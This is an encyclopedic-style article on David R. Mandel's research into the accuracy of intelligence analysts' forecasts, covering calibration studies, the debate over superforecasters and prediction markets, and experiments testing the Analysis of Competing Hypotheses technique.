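# David R. Mandel: Research on Judgment and Forecasting in Intelligence Analysis

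## Who is David Mandel, and how did a psychologist come to study intelligence analysis?

David R. Mandel is a Canadian psychologist who studies how people estimate probabilities and make decisions when the facts are uncertain. Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine, lists him as a senior defence scientist in Toronto with Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the research agency of the Department of National Defence, and as an adjunct professor of psychology at York University. Much of his work since the late 2000s concerns intelligence analysts, the government employees who use reports from abroad to forecast events. In his best-known study, published in 2014, he and Alan Barnes, who ran a team of such analysts, compared about 1,500 of the analysts' forecasts with what happened.

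The forecasts come from strategic intelligence, which assesses political and security conditions abroad for senior decision-makers. One of them, which Mandel published in edited form in Policy Options in 2014, puts the chance that either of two countries will choose to start an offensive war within six months at one in ten. Mandel likes to cite Sherman Kent, the CIA officer whom many regard as the father of modern intelligence analysis. Kent had observed half a century earlier that intelligence consists mostly of human judgment rather than hard fact, and that the judgments leaders care about most are about the future.

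Mandel and Daniel Irwin, a regular co-author of his since 2018, point out that most agencies do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know how accurate they are or in which direction they err (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Part of the reason is that the work is tedious. Someone has to go back months later, work out what each sentence predicted and look up what happened. When governments do examine their intelligence services, it is usually after a failure or a near miss. In *Canadian Perspectives*, a talk to a US National Academy of Sciences committee, Mandel (2009) compared such reviews to autopsies. They may explain one bad forecast, but they cannot show what share of forecasts were bad, because nobody holds an inquiry into the ones that came true. The rules that agencies do enforce, such as the US directive on analytic standards, mostly cover how analysts work rather than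 how often they are right. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) noted that no one had made a concerted effort to measure accuracy over a large set of assessments.

Forecasting researchers distinguish calibration from discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events a 75% chance, about three-quarters of them occur. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If 30% of the events in a set occur, someone who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events to expect. The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded 1 if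 the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

### Early research

Mandel worked on other subjects first. He began publishing in the early 1990s, often with the psychologist Darrin Lehman, and two of his early papers already dealt with professionals who must make decisions with poor information. Mandel, Lehman and John Yuille studied how police officers and social workers reason about whether to remove a child from home, and whether the hypotheses people form and the information they seek predict their decisions.

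Mandel's main line of work, though, was causal reasoning. Many psychologists of the time thought that people find the cause of an event by counterfactual thinking, or imagining how things might have gone otherwise. Suppose a drunk driver hits a man who is driving home by an unusual route. People readily say "if only he had gone the usual way", yet they see the drunk driver, not the route, as the cause of the crash. Mandel and Lehman argued in 1996, from three studies with scenarios, that "if only" thoughts mostly track how someone could have prevented an outcome, whereas judgments of cause track what generally goes along with such outcomes. By 2003 Mandel was at the University of Victoria, and in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, Mandel (2003) made a comparison that he said earlier research had skipped. In three experiments, some participants thought about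 what a person in a story could have done differently and others about what the person had in fact done. Everyone then judged cause, blame, preventability and control. The two kinds of thinking did not differ reliably in their effect on judgments of cause. This counts against the view that counterfactuals have a special role, although a null result in three experiments does not rule out a small one.

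He took a similarly contrary position on framing effects, the changes in people's choices that come from describing the same options in different words. In the classic problem, a disease threatens 600 people. When told that a programme will save 200, most people prefer it to a gamble with the same expected result. When told that 400 will die under the programme, most prefer the gamble. Psychologists usually consider this irrational, since the two descriptions appear to say the same thing. In a 2001 paper, Mandel separated features of the wording that the standard problem varies together. In 2014 he argued that people tend to read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400". On that reading the first description is better news than the second, so it is sensible to choose differently. In his experiments the effect disappeared once the wording said "exactly". Joseph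 Simmons and Leif Nelson reported that the effect survived precise wording in their own test, and Mandel posted a reply in 2020, so the question remains open. Mandel later returned to the concern that readers may take a quantity to mean something other than what the writer intended, in his research on how analysts express probability.

In a 1998 article, Mandel disputed social psychology's standard explanation of the Holocaust, which rested on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. In those experiments, ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Mandel called the explanation "the obedience alibi" and used Milgram's own data to argue against it. Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room or when other participants refused to go on. Mandel compared those results with the record of Reserve Police Battalion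 101, a German unit whose commander offered his men the chance to stand aside before their first massacre in Poland. Very few took it. If obedience to a present and insistent authority were the explanation, far more of them should have. Mandel accepted Milgram's laboratory findings but disputed the conclusions Milgram drew from them. The work also left him interested in the people who instigate mass violence, as opposed to those who carry it out, and he published several papers on them in the following decade.

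Mandel's research on probability leads most directly to his intelligence work. Neurotree's *David R. Mandel* entry, in a user-edited family tree of academics, lists Gaëlle Villejoubert as his graduate student from 1998 to 2001. In 2002 the two published a paper on what they called the inverse fallacy, in which people asked for the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence often answer with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Mandel later built a training example for analysts in which the mistake is easy to make. An analyst suspects that a man is an insurgent, and the man has tested positive for explosive residue. One in ten people in the area is an insurgent, and the test comes up positive for 90% of insurgents and 40% of everyone else. Of 1,000 local people, 90 of the 100 insurgents would test positive, as would 360 of the 900 others, so the probability that the man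 is an insurgent is 90 in 450, or 20%. Many people would say 90%, which is the probability that an insurgent tests positive.

Errors like this one tend to break the rules of probability in ways researchers can detect without knowing the true answer, for instance when someone's probabilities for "insurgent" and "not an insurgent" don't add up to 100%. Psychologists call agreement with the rules of probability coherence. In 2005 Mandel published a test of whether people's estimates of the risk of a terrorist attack were coherent. By then, his laboratory research was close to the work of his eventual employer.

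### The move to defence research

Mandel edited *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking* (2005) with Denis Hilton and Patrizia Catellani. His biography on The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book describes him as a defence scientist with the Department of National Defence. By 2007 he was writing technical reports for DRDC's Toronto laboratory, including one on what "risk" should mean in military decisions. A later biography from the same bookshop also lists him as an adjunct professor at the University of Toronto. By 2020 he was an adjunct at York, according to a contributor note in which he also listed five books written or edited with others. DRDC was still issuing reports under his name in 2024.

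In January 2008 DRDC Toronto set up the Thinking, Risk, and Intelligence Group, which Mandel headed, to apply behavioural science to the way Canada's defence and security services manage risk and produce intelligence. Mandel described it as the only group in the country with that aim. He told the Washington meeting in May 2009 that it had four behavioural scientists and ran projects of three to four years, each with a budget of $250,000 a year. One early project, with the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence, tested whether a short lesson built on examples like the insurgent problem improved trainees' reasoning. Another was the study of forecasts with Barnes. Members of the laboratory also asked practitioners what they needed, in interviews with Canadian intelligence managers and then in four focus groups with people from across the intelligence community.

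Getting access to analysts was hard. A university psychologist can recruit undergraduates by the hundred, but analysts are few and busy, and their products are secret. Mandel listed the requirements as trust, a shared understanding of who does what, institutional support, and patience. The National Research Council's *Introduction* (2010) to its summary of a different workshop, on testing behavioural-science methods in the field for intelligence and counterintelligence, describes him explaining how the behavioural sciences could benefit analysis and why intelligence agencies should build a partnership with the scientists. He returned to the theme in a white paper for a US defence workshop, Mandel (2013), in *Challenges and opportunities for defence and security science in the human domain*. The subject is slightly dry compared with Milgram and counterfactuals, which he had been writing about,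 but the rest of his research on analysts depended on it.

### Barnes's records

Mandel's most important partnership came about by luck when he met Alan Barnes around 2007. Barnes directed the analysts covering the Middle East and Africa in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat of the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Following an old idea of Kent's, he had given his division a fixed set of probability terms, each tied to a number. "Very unlikely" meant one chance in ten and "almost certain" meant nine in ten. Analysts had to choose a number from 0/10 to 10/10 before they chose the matching words. The division kept the numbers but included only the words in the reports it sent to readers.

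Barnes had also begun, on his own initiative, to go back and record how the forecast events turned out, which he thought of as quality control. Mandel recalled in Policy Options that he pointed out that Barnes had already made a quantitative study of accuracy possible, and offered "to turn the statistical crank".

By 2009 they had a first batch of 51 intelligence memoranda, written by nine analysts between March 2005 and October 2006. Mandel reported that these contained 649 predictions, of which 580 could be coded as having come true or not. The other 69 were too ambiguous to score. The collection eventually covered about six years and just over 1,500 scorable forecasts, with notes on whether the analyst was junior or senior, how hard the forecast was and how much it mattered for policy. The division had data a psychologist could use because its director already cared about rigour and made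 his staff write down numbers. Agencies that never did so left nothing comparable to score, and there is no particular reason to think their analysts forecast equally well.

### NATO groups and collaborators

Mandel's work for NATO began with his other interest, political violence. He contributed two chapters to the 2011 final report of HFM-140, a NATO research group on the psychological, organizational and cultural aspects of terrorism. One dealt with emotion and the perception of risk, and the other with how instigators draw people into violent extremism, a question that goes back to his criticism of Milgram.

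He then chaired his own group, SAS-114, on assessing and communicating uncertainty in intelligence. It published the proceedings of a workshop in 2018 and a final report in 2020, which Mandel edited. The report is well over 300 pages long and is partly a collection of previously published journal papers. Its chapters cover monitoring forecasting skill, grading sources for reliability, British and American policies for expressing probability, and intelligence professionals' views of the standards they work under. It is probably the most convenient place to see how the parts of his research on intelligence fit together.

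Irwin, who co-wrote several of the chapters with Mandel, collected and compared the schemes that intelligence organizations use to rate their sources and to state probability and confidence. Irwin and Mandel also wrote the 2021 review of the forecasting research. Mandeep Dhami, a decision psychologist at Middlesex University, has collaborated with Mandel for longer than anyone else in this group. Their early papers were about prisoners, including how prisoners' thoughts of what they might have done differently relate to guilt and shame. Later they tested a standard technique that analysts use to weigh competing hypotheses, and compared words with numbers as ways to convey probability. Dhami has also studied the second topic separately. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) showed that analysts use a wide range of expressions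 for uncertainty, but not all the phrases in the official lists.

Mandel's best-known collaborator is Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and later helped run the forecasting tournaments that produced the term "superforecaster". He and Mandel have written mainly about the methods that agencies teach their analysts to reduce bias, and about how little those methods have been tested. Tetlock had earlier found that his experts were overconfident and that many did barely better than chance. Mandel knew this research, so he had little reason to expect much from the few analysts in a Canadian government office who were the subject of his project with Barnes.

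## How accurate are intelligence forecasts, and do crowds do better?

The Canadian analysts were good forecasters. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by the 15 analysts in Barnes's division, covering March 2005 to December 2011. In 94% of them, the event happened when the analyst had put its probability above 50%, or didn't happen when the analyst had put it at 50% or below. Tetlock's political experts had done much worse, so it matters how Mandel and Barnes got their numbers.

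### Scoring the forecasts

The division's reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter explained past or current events, and another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). That left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Analysts assigned a numerical probability to 1,943 of these, choosing among nine values (0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 chances in ten). The others used words such as "could" and "might", which the division thought too vague to translate into numbers. Managers reviewed the forecasts and colleagues often commented on drafts, so the scores reflect the division's output more than any one person's judgment.

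Two experts from outside the division then judged whether the forecast events had happened. They coded separate batches, except for 50 forecasts that both coded as a check. They agreed on 90% of those. They couldn't give a clear yes or no for about a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities, usually because the wording was vague and the evidence was mixed. Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main analysis, along with 48 that came from teams or lacked background data.

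One of their measures of discrimination was the area under the ROC curve. The curve shows how many real events a forecaster would catch, and how many false alarms they would raise, as the threshold for raising an alarm is lowered. The area under it is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The analysts scored 0.940. Senior analysts scored somewhat higher than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909), and scores were higher for easier forecasts than for harder ones (0.966 against 0.913).

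The mean Brier score was 0.074, where someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25. Researchers usually break this score into an uncertainty term, minus a discrimination term, plus a calibration term. For the Canadian forecasts the sum is

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The uncertainty term depends only on b, the share of events that happened, and equals b × (1 − b). A forecaster who gave b as the probability of every event would get the same score. A value of 0.240 means that b was about 40% or 60%, so the outcomes were quite evenly mixed and nobody could have scored well by always predicting "yes" or always predicting "no".

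The discrimination term compares the share of events that happened at each of the nine probability values with the overall share. It is the average squared difference between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts at each value. Dividing the discrimination term (0.182) by the variance in outcomes (0.240) shows that the forecasts explained 76% of that variance. Tetlock's best forecasters explained about 20%. The calibration term is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the share of events that happened at that value, so zero is perfect.

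Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence. Events that the analysts gave a 75% chance happened more often than that, and events they gave a 25% chance happened less often. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply choosing probabilities near the middle of the scale. On the study's index, the median forecast was underconfident by 10.6 percentage points on harder questions and 4.4 on easier ones, and by 7.1 points on more important questions and 4.4 on less important ones. The effect of difficulty is unusual, because people normally become overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggested that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences. The results fit this explanation, but the study could not test it.

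### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

If an office is underconfident in a steady way, someone can correct its forecasts after the analysts have made them. Mandel and Barnes used a rule that turns a forecast f into a new forecast t:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

The rule leaves forecasts unchanged when a is 1 and pushes them away from 0.5 when a is larger, though a forecast of exactly 0.5 stays the same. The researchers tried values of a from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. With that value, a forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.75^2.2 / (0.75^2.2 + 0.25^2.2), which is roughly 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.047), or about 0.92.

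This rule reduced the average miscalibration, which they calculated as the square root of the calibration term, from 12.7% to 4.2%. The division's scale had no 92%, so they also tried rounding each result to the nearest value on the scale. Six in ten became 7.5 in ten, and 7.5 in ten became nine in ten. This reduced miscalibration to 4.6%, which was nearly as good, and the rounded version would be much easier for an office to use.

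The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 to fit the same forecasts on which they measured the gain. The rounded version also turns "nine in ten" into a certainty, which is awkward for an intelligence service to report. Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy the rule without first studying their own records. They added that policymakers who know a source is underconfident may already be adjusting for it, in which case applying the rule would correct the forecasts twice.

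### Were the questions easy?

The 94% may be too high because the study left out forecasts with vague wording or ambiguous outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes put the ambiguous outcomes back, coding them as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 according to which way the evidence leaned, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090. When they instead put back the vaguely worded forecasts and treated each one as 50%, it worsened to 0.097. Both scores are still very good. The check on ambiguous outcomes is lenient, however. A forecast of 90% scores only 0.16 if the outcome is coded as 0.5, but would score 0.81 if a stricter judge decided that the event hadn't happened.

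A harder problem is that the analysts chose their own questions. Managers usually assign or approve the subjects, but analysts decide which predictions to make about them and may prefer ones they feel able to make. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who works with him at the University of Pennsylvania, worried about "apple-orange comparisons" in *Judging political judgment* (2014), a commentary in the same journal. Tetlock's experts had often forecast five years ahead or more, anonymously and with little at stake. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59% covered less than six months and 96% less than a year, and the analysts had to answer for them.

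Tetlock and Mellers also noted that more than half of the Canadian forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Coders had rated 55% of the forecasts "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers asked "Harder than what?" The coders also made these ratings after the events, when hindsight can distort them. For example, if the question was whether Chinese and Japanese forces would have a fatal clash by some date, and they didn't, a rater may call it easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer.

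Forecasters in a US government tournament offer a slightly better comparison, because their questions covered similar periods. Tetlock and Mellers reported that the best teams there had Brier scores similar to the Canadians'. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues reported that their best algorithms were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure and the Canadians' 94% can't be used to rank the two groups, because the questions were different. Tetlock and Mellers concluded that Tetlock's earlier book had not shown analysts to be hopelessly miscalibrated, and that the new study had not shown them to be typically well calibrated. That seems right, because the new study covered only one Canadian division, whose director cared about numbers, and that is a small sample of the world's intelligence offices.

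Other Canadian studies widen the sample a little. In *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014) analysed 1,422 forecasts, some from interdepartmental committee reports, and also found high accuracy and underconfidence. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) directly addressed how easy the forecasts were. They extracted 3,622 forecasts that used words rather than numbers, and could score 2,013 of them by translating terms such as "likely" into probabilities. Again, calibration and discrimination were very good and the analysts were underconfident.

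The forecasts that analysts made with near certainty (5% or less, or 95% or more) were worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't than the less certain forecasts were. If easy questions explained the analysts' accuracy, one would expect the near-certain forecasts to do best. The "key judgments", the main conclusions at the head of a report, were also as accurate as the rest. This is decent evidence that trivial predictions didn't inflate the analysts' accuracy. It doesn't fully answer Tetlock and Mellers, because no outsiders forecast the same events, so nobody knows how well an informed newspaper reader would have done.

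The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, were too imprecise to score. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the full set would still be far more accurate than guesswork even if each of these were counted as a 50% forecast. But a policymaker can't do much with a forecast that is too imprecise to score. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this work and found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers. But their new analyses showed that accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted the verbal terms themselves. The good scores for verbal forecasts therefore depend on how the researchers translated the terms, and the officials who received the reports may have got less accurate forecasts.

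### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

Analysts can be accurate and still do worse than a well-organized crowd. The most famous evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and Mellers led in the US tournament. The team won in all four years of the tournament, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's method. Volunteers from around the world gave probabilities for hundreds of events and revised them as often as they liked. Each year the team gave the most accurate 2% the title of superforecaster. Algorithms combined the volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. They often then pushed the combined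 forecast away from 50%, much as Mandel and Barnes had done with the Canadian data.

People often say that the tournament's superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30%. The figure comes from a November 2013 column by David Ignatius in the Washington Post, which said that the tournament's "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications. Writers later supported it with an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, point out that this paper can't have been Ignatius's main source, because fewer than a fifth of its 139 questions had closed when he published his column.

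Goldstein's team compared two ways of combining forecasts: a prediction market on a classified network, where US intelligence analysts traded points instead of money, and the Good Judgment Project's most accurate algorithm. The algorithm's error score was 34.7% lower. Because it drew on both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, the result doesn't isolate the accuracy of superforecasters. It also doesn't show how any individual would compare with any analyst.

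How the forecasts were combined may explain much of the gap. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), noted that when the project's volunteers traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The review at first described the winning algorithm as the work of superforecasters, but corrected this after a reader objected and Good Judgment confirmed the point. The closest thing to a direct test is indirect evidence from the following year, when superforecasters had their own market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report no significant difference between that market and the same algorithm.

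Mandel contributed slightly to the confusion. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), which he and Tetlock co-authored, cited Goldstein's paper for the statement that superforecasters had outperformed US analysts by roughly 30%.

### The dispute over the prediction market

Two years later Mandel took the other side of a similar question. Most US intelligence reports don't give numerical probabilities, so someone has to supply them before the reports can be compared with a prediction market. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) had proposed asking several people to read a report and estimate the probability it implied. In one declassified estimate on Iraq, for example, analysts judged that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence. Five readers put the implied probability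 that outside actors would not be a major driver at between 70% and 85%. When the method was applied to 144 events from ten public documents, the inferred probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, differing from the observed frequencies by about 10 percentage points.

Stastny and Lehner (2018) used a version of it in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They drew 99 questions from 41 US intelligence reports and posted them on the classified market. Five experienced analysts who took no part in the market read the reports, though only two or three of them handled most questions. Each reader gave a personal forecast, read the report and stated the probability it implied. The reader then adjusted that probability for later events and updated the personal forecast. The market's forecasts were off by 0.302 on average, and the reports'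 forecasts, as the readers understood them, were off by 0.416.

Stastny and Lehner knew that the market had fresher information, because its questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead was smaller when the delay was long, and it remained when readers took current events into account. They concluded that crowds forecast better than experts.

In a commentary, *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) used their data to calculate mean Brier scores for all the forecasts, including the readers' own.

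| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimates, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers did about as well as the market, since the difference between 0.188 and 0.194 is well within chance. After reading the reports, they may have done slightly better than the market, but that difference was not statistically significant either. If five people forecasting alone can match the market, its lead over the reports is poor evidence for the wisdom of crowds. The readers did worse than the market only when they were interpreting someone else's report.

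Mandel thought the problem was the task of turning a long report into a single number. This is hard to do, and people who have just written down their own forecast are likely to lean on it. The readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the ones they inferred from the reports. Across the five readers, average accuracy on their own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with average accuracy on the inferred ones. If he was right, the study had mostly compared the market with five analysts outside it, and the reports would have looked better or worse with different readers.

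Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that some correlation between readers' own views and their interpretations of a report is inevitable. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies the forecasts from a weather site, the two lists will agree closely because both are warmer in summer. They argued that a better test is whether readers' interpretations match their own views more closely than other readers' views. The average correlation was 0.43 within readers and 0.26 across them. The difference between the squares of these figures attributes about 12% of the variance to bias. They added that a vague report has no true probability hidden in it for readers to recover. They had measured the reports as readers understood them, and if readers bring their own opinions to a report, that may be one reason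 reports inform people poorly.

Lehner and Stastny have the better argument about the size of the bias. The correlation of 0.98 comes from five people who answered different sets of questions, and anyone with a harder set would tend to score worse on both tasks. But they did not answer the more damaging finding, that individual readers had matched the market. Their defence also changes what the study shows. For 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, interpretations were at least 50 percentage points apart. Reports that unclear serve their readers badly, but analysts could fix that by writing down the probabilities, without using a market.

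Mandel pointed out that even a clear win for the market would have been hard to explain, because traders choose their questions, update when they like and see their results, while analysts who write reports mostly can't. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts using the official probability phrases and others using numbers. Agencies rarely allow such trials. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) describes how US agencies sponsored crowd forecasting for a decade but had difficulty working it into their reports.

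### Mandel on superforecasters

Mandel does not criticize the idea that some people forecast better than others. The 2019 paper is about one comparison, and he wrote that its results "neither confirm, nor deny" the value of prediction markets in intelligence. He had already urged agencies to track their accuracy and to look at recalibration and aggregation. *Scoping the future with theory-driven models* (Mandel, 2021) is a response to *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock's (2021) article on simulation as a forecasting method, rather than an attack on superforecasters.

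The 2017 paper with Mellers and Tetlock supports the view that superforecasters have real skill. A forecaster who ranks first by luck should do worse the next year, but superforecasters became more accurate after the project put them in elite teams. The paper's own surveys compared superforecasters with less accurate volunteers and University of Pennsylvania undergraduates on other kinds of judgment. Participants read invented intelligence statements, such as that China was "likely" to seize a disputed shoal, and said what probability the word meant. A consistent reader gives "likely" much the same probability whatever the event. The surveys also tested coherence, including with probability puzzles like Mandel's insurgent example.

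Superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on every standard. But the comparison volunteers had worked alone and without training in probability, so the surveys can't show how much of the superforecasters' advantage was talent and how much came from their time in the project.

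## Which methods improve analysts' judgments and the way they report them?

Intelligence agencies have mostly tried to improve analysts' judgment by teaching them structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and reduce bias. After the September 11 attacks and the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 that made such techniques mandatory, and other countries followed. Mandel's experiments suggest that the best-known technique doesn't help analysts estimate probabilities. Short lessons in probability have done better, and so has applying simple arithmetic to analysts' finished judgments, though the evidence for these methods has gaps too.

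### Methods adopted on authority

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, traced the standard methods to a few respected insiders, including Kent and Richards Heuer. Heuer was a CIA officer who became interested in analytic method through the case of the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko. He concluded that American intelligence had been too quick to see Nosenko as a plant and had not looked hard enough for other explanations. He was well read in psychology but had no training in experiments, and he didn't test the methods he invented.

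In 2010, members of an online forum suggested testing Heuer's main technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Heuer asked whether common sense wasn't enough. He wrote that if an experiment didn't copy exactly how agencies used ACH, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment". This was an odd position for someone who had warned analysts against favouring their own hypotheses, but Mandel and Tetlock didn't much blame him, since most people notice bias more easily in others than in themselves.

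They gave two reasons why common sense might fail here. First, many biases have an opposite, so a correction can overshoot. Second, a course that only warns against overconfidence may lower everyone's confidence, which helps overconfident people but harms everyone else. The usual warning would have been bad advice for the Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored, because they were underconfident.

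The other reason is noise, or random variation between judgments that ought to agree. Agencies focus on bias and largely neglect noise. A technique with many loosely defined steps may add noise because analysts can carry out each step differently.

### How ACH works

An analyst using ACH lists the possible hypotheses as the columns of a table and the items of evidence as the rows. The analyst then goes row by row, rating how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Next, the analyst drops evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses and adds up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few critical items, reports the conclusions and lists future events that would signal a change.

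In the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), positive ratings don't count towards a hypothesis's total. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave an example in which five items of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. ACH ranks B above A, although four of the five items strongly favour A. ACH also doesn't make analysts consider how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) pointed out that it will therefore depart from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, when some hypotheses start out much likelier than others.

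Noise can arise when analysts who agree about the evidence use the rating scale differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All of them give A a total of −5. The first rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A first. The second is more reluctant to use −2, rates each item against B as −1, and ranks B first. The third uses a mixture of the two ratings for B and gets a tie.

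### Testing ACH on analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami recruited 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, and randomly assigned half to take their scheduled ACH training before the experiment. The other half took the training after it and could use any approach to the task.

The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts learned how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, and which of these characteristics the man had. If one treats the characteristics as independent, Bayes's theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes, in the same order.

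| Measure | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability (0 is perfect) | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 154% | 177% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Correlation of analysts' ratings of each clue's usefulness with its real usefulness | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Neither group did well, given that random answers would have had an average error of 0.33. Only the last of the four differences was statistically significant, and it favours ACH. Analysts who used ACH seem to have learned which clues mattered by going through the evidence row by row, but the ones who judged the clues better were no more accurate in their final probabilities, whereas in the other group they were.

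The experiment is therefore good evidence that ACH didn't help much and weaker evidence that it did harm. Mandel and Tetlock overstated the result when they cited it as showing that ACH users were "significantly more susceptible" to giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The difference between the groups' sums was not statistically significant, although excessive sums accounted for a significantly larger share of the ACH group's error.

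*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) strengthened the case that ACH does harm. Participants standing in for analysts judged probabilities before and after using ACH, and their judgments became less coherent. The researchers also tried a procedure that breaks Bayes's theorem into steps and, unlike ACH, is logically sound. It didn't improve accuracy either, so Heuer's scoring rule can't be the whole problem. When two clues always occurred together, and so amounted to one piece of evidence, ACH users tended to count that evidence twice.

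### The defence of ACH

Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends the method particularly for controversial issues, because it leaves an audit trail that shows what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. The accuracy measures above don't capture that benefit. Real analysts also have to think of the hypotheses and find the evidence, while the participants in these experiments were given both, with exact percentages. ACH is meant to organize a confusing problem, so it may not help when the problem is already organized. Some older evidence also favours ACH. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared it with less formal approaches in a 2000 paper and found that it offered a significant advantage (Federation of American Scientists, 2006).

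Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami replied that they saw no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should work on a harder one. That isn't very convincing, for the reason just given, and a more realistic test is a better reply. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian university graduates six criminal cases in which the evidence was described in words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Since such cases have no exact right answer, they asked the participants what the words and reliability ratings meant to them, then checked whether their conclusions followed from those answers. ACH users did no better than people using no technique. They also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it supported the one it mentioned. But these participants weren't analysts, and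 they too were given the hypotheses at the start.

In 2024 Mandel and John Wilcox, a cognitive scientist, reviewed six experiments on ACH. They concluded that the method had little or no benefit for the quality of judgment and might reduce it, though parts of it might be useful, and they advised agencies to stop requiring it. Mandel had worked on several of the experiments, so a review by someone else would carry more weight. Still, other researchers' results are not much more favorable to ACH. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that it didn't reduce confirmation bias. Paul Lehner found in 2008, in a study with only 24 participants, that it reduced the bias in people who weren't analysts but not in analysts. Mandel and Wilcox's conclusion seems fair for estimating probabilities. It is still unclear whether ACH helps a team think of an explanation it would otherwise have missed.

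### Correcting and combining judgments

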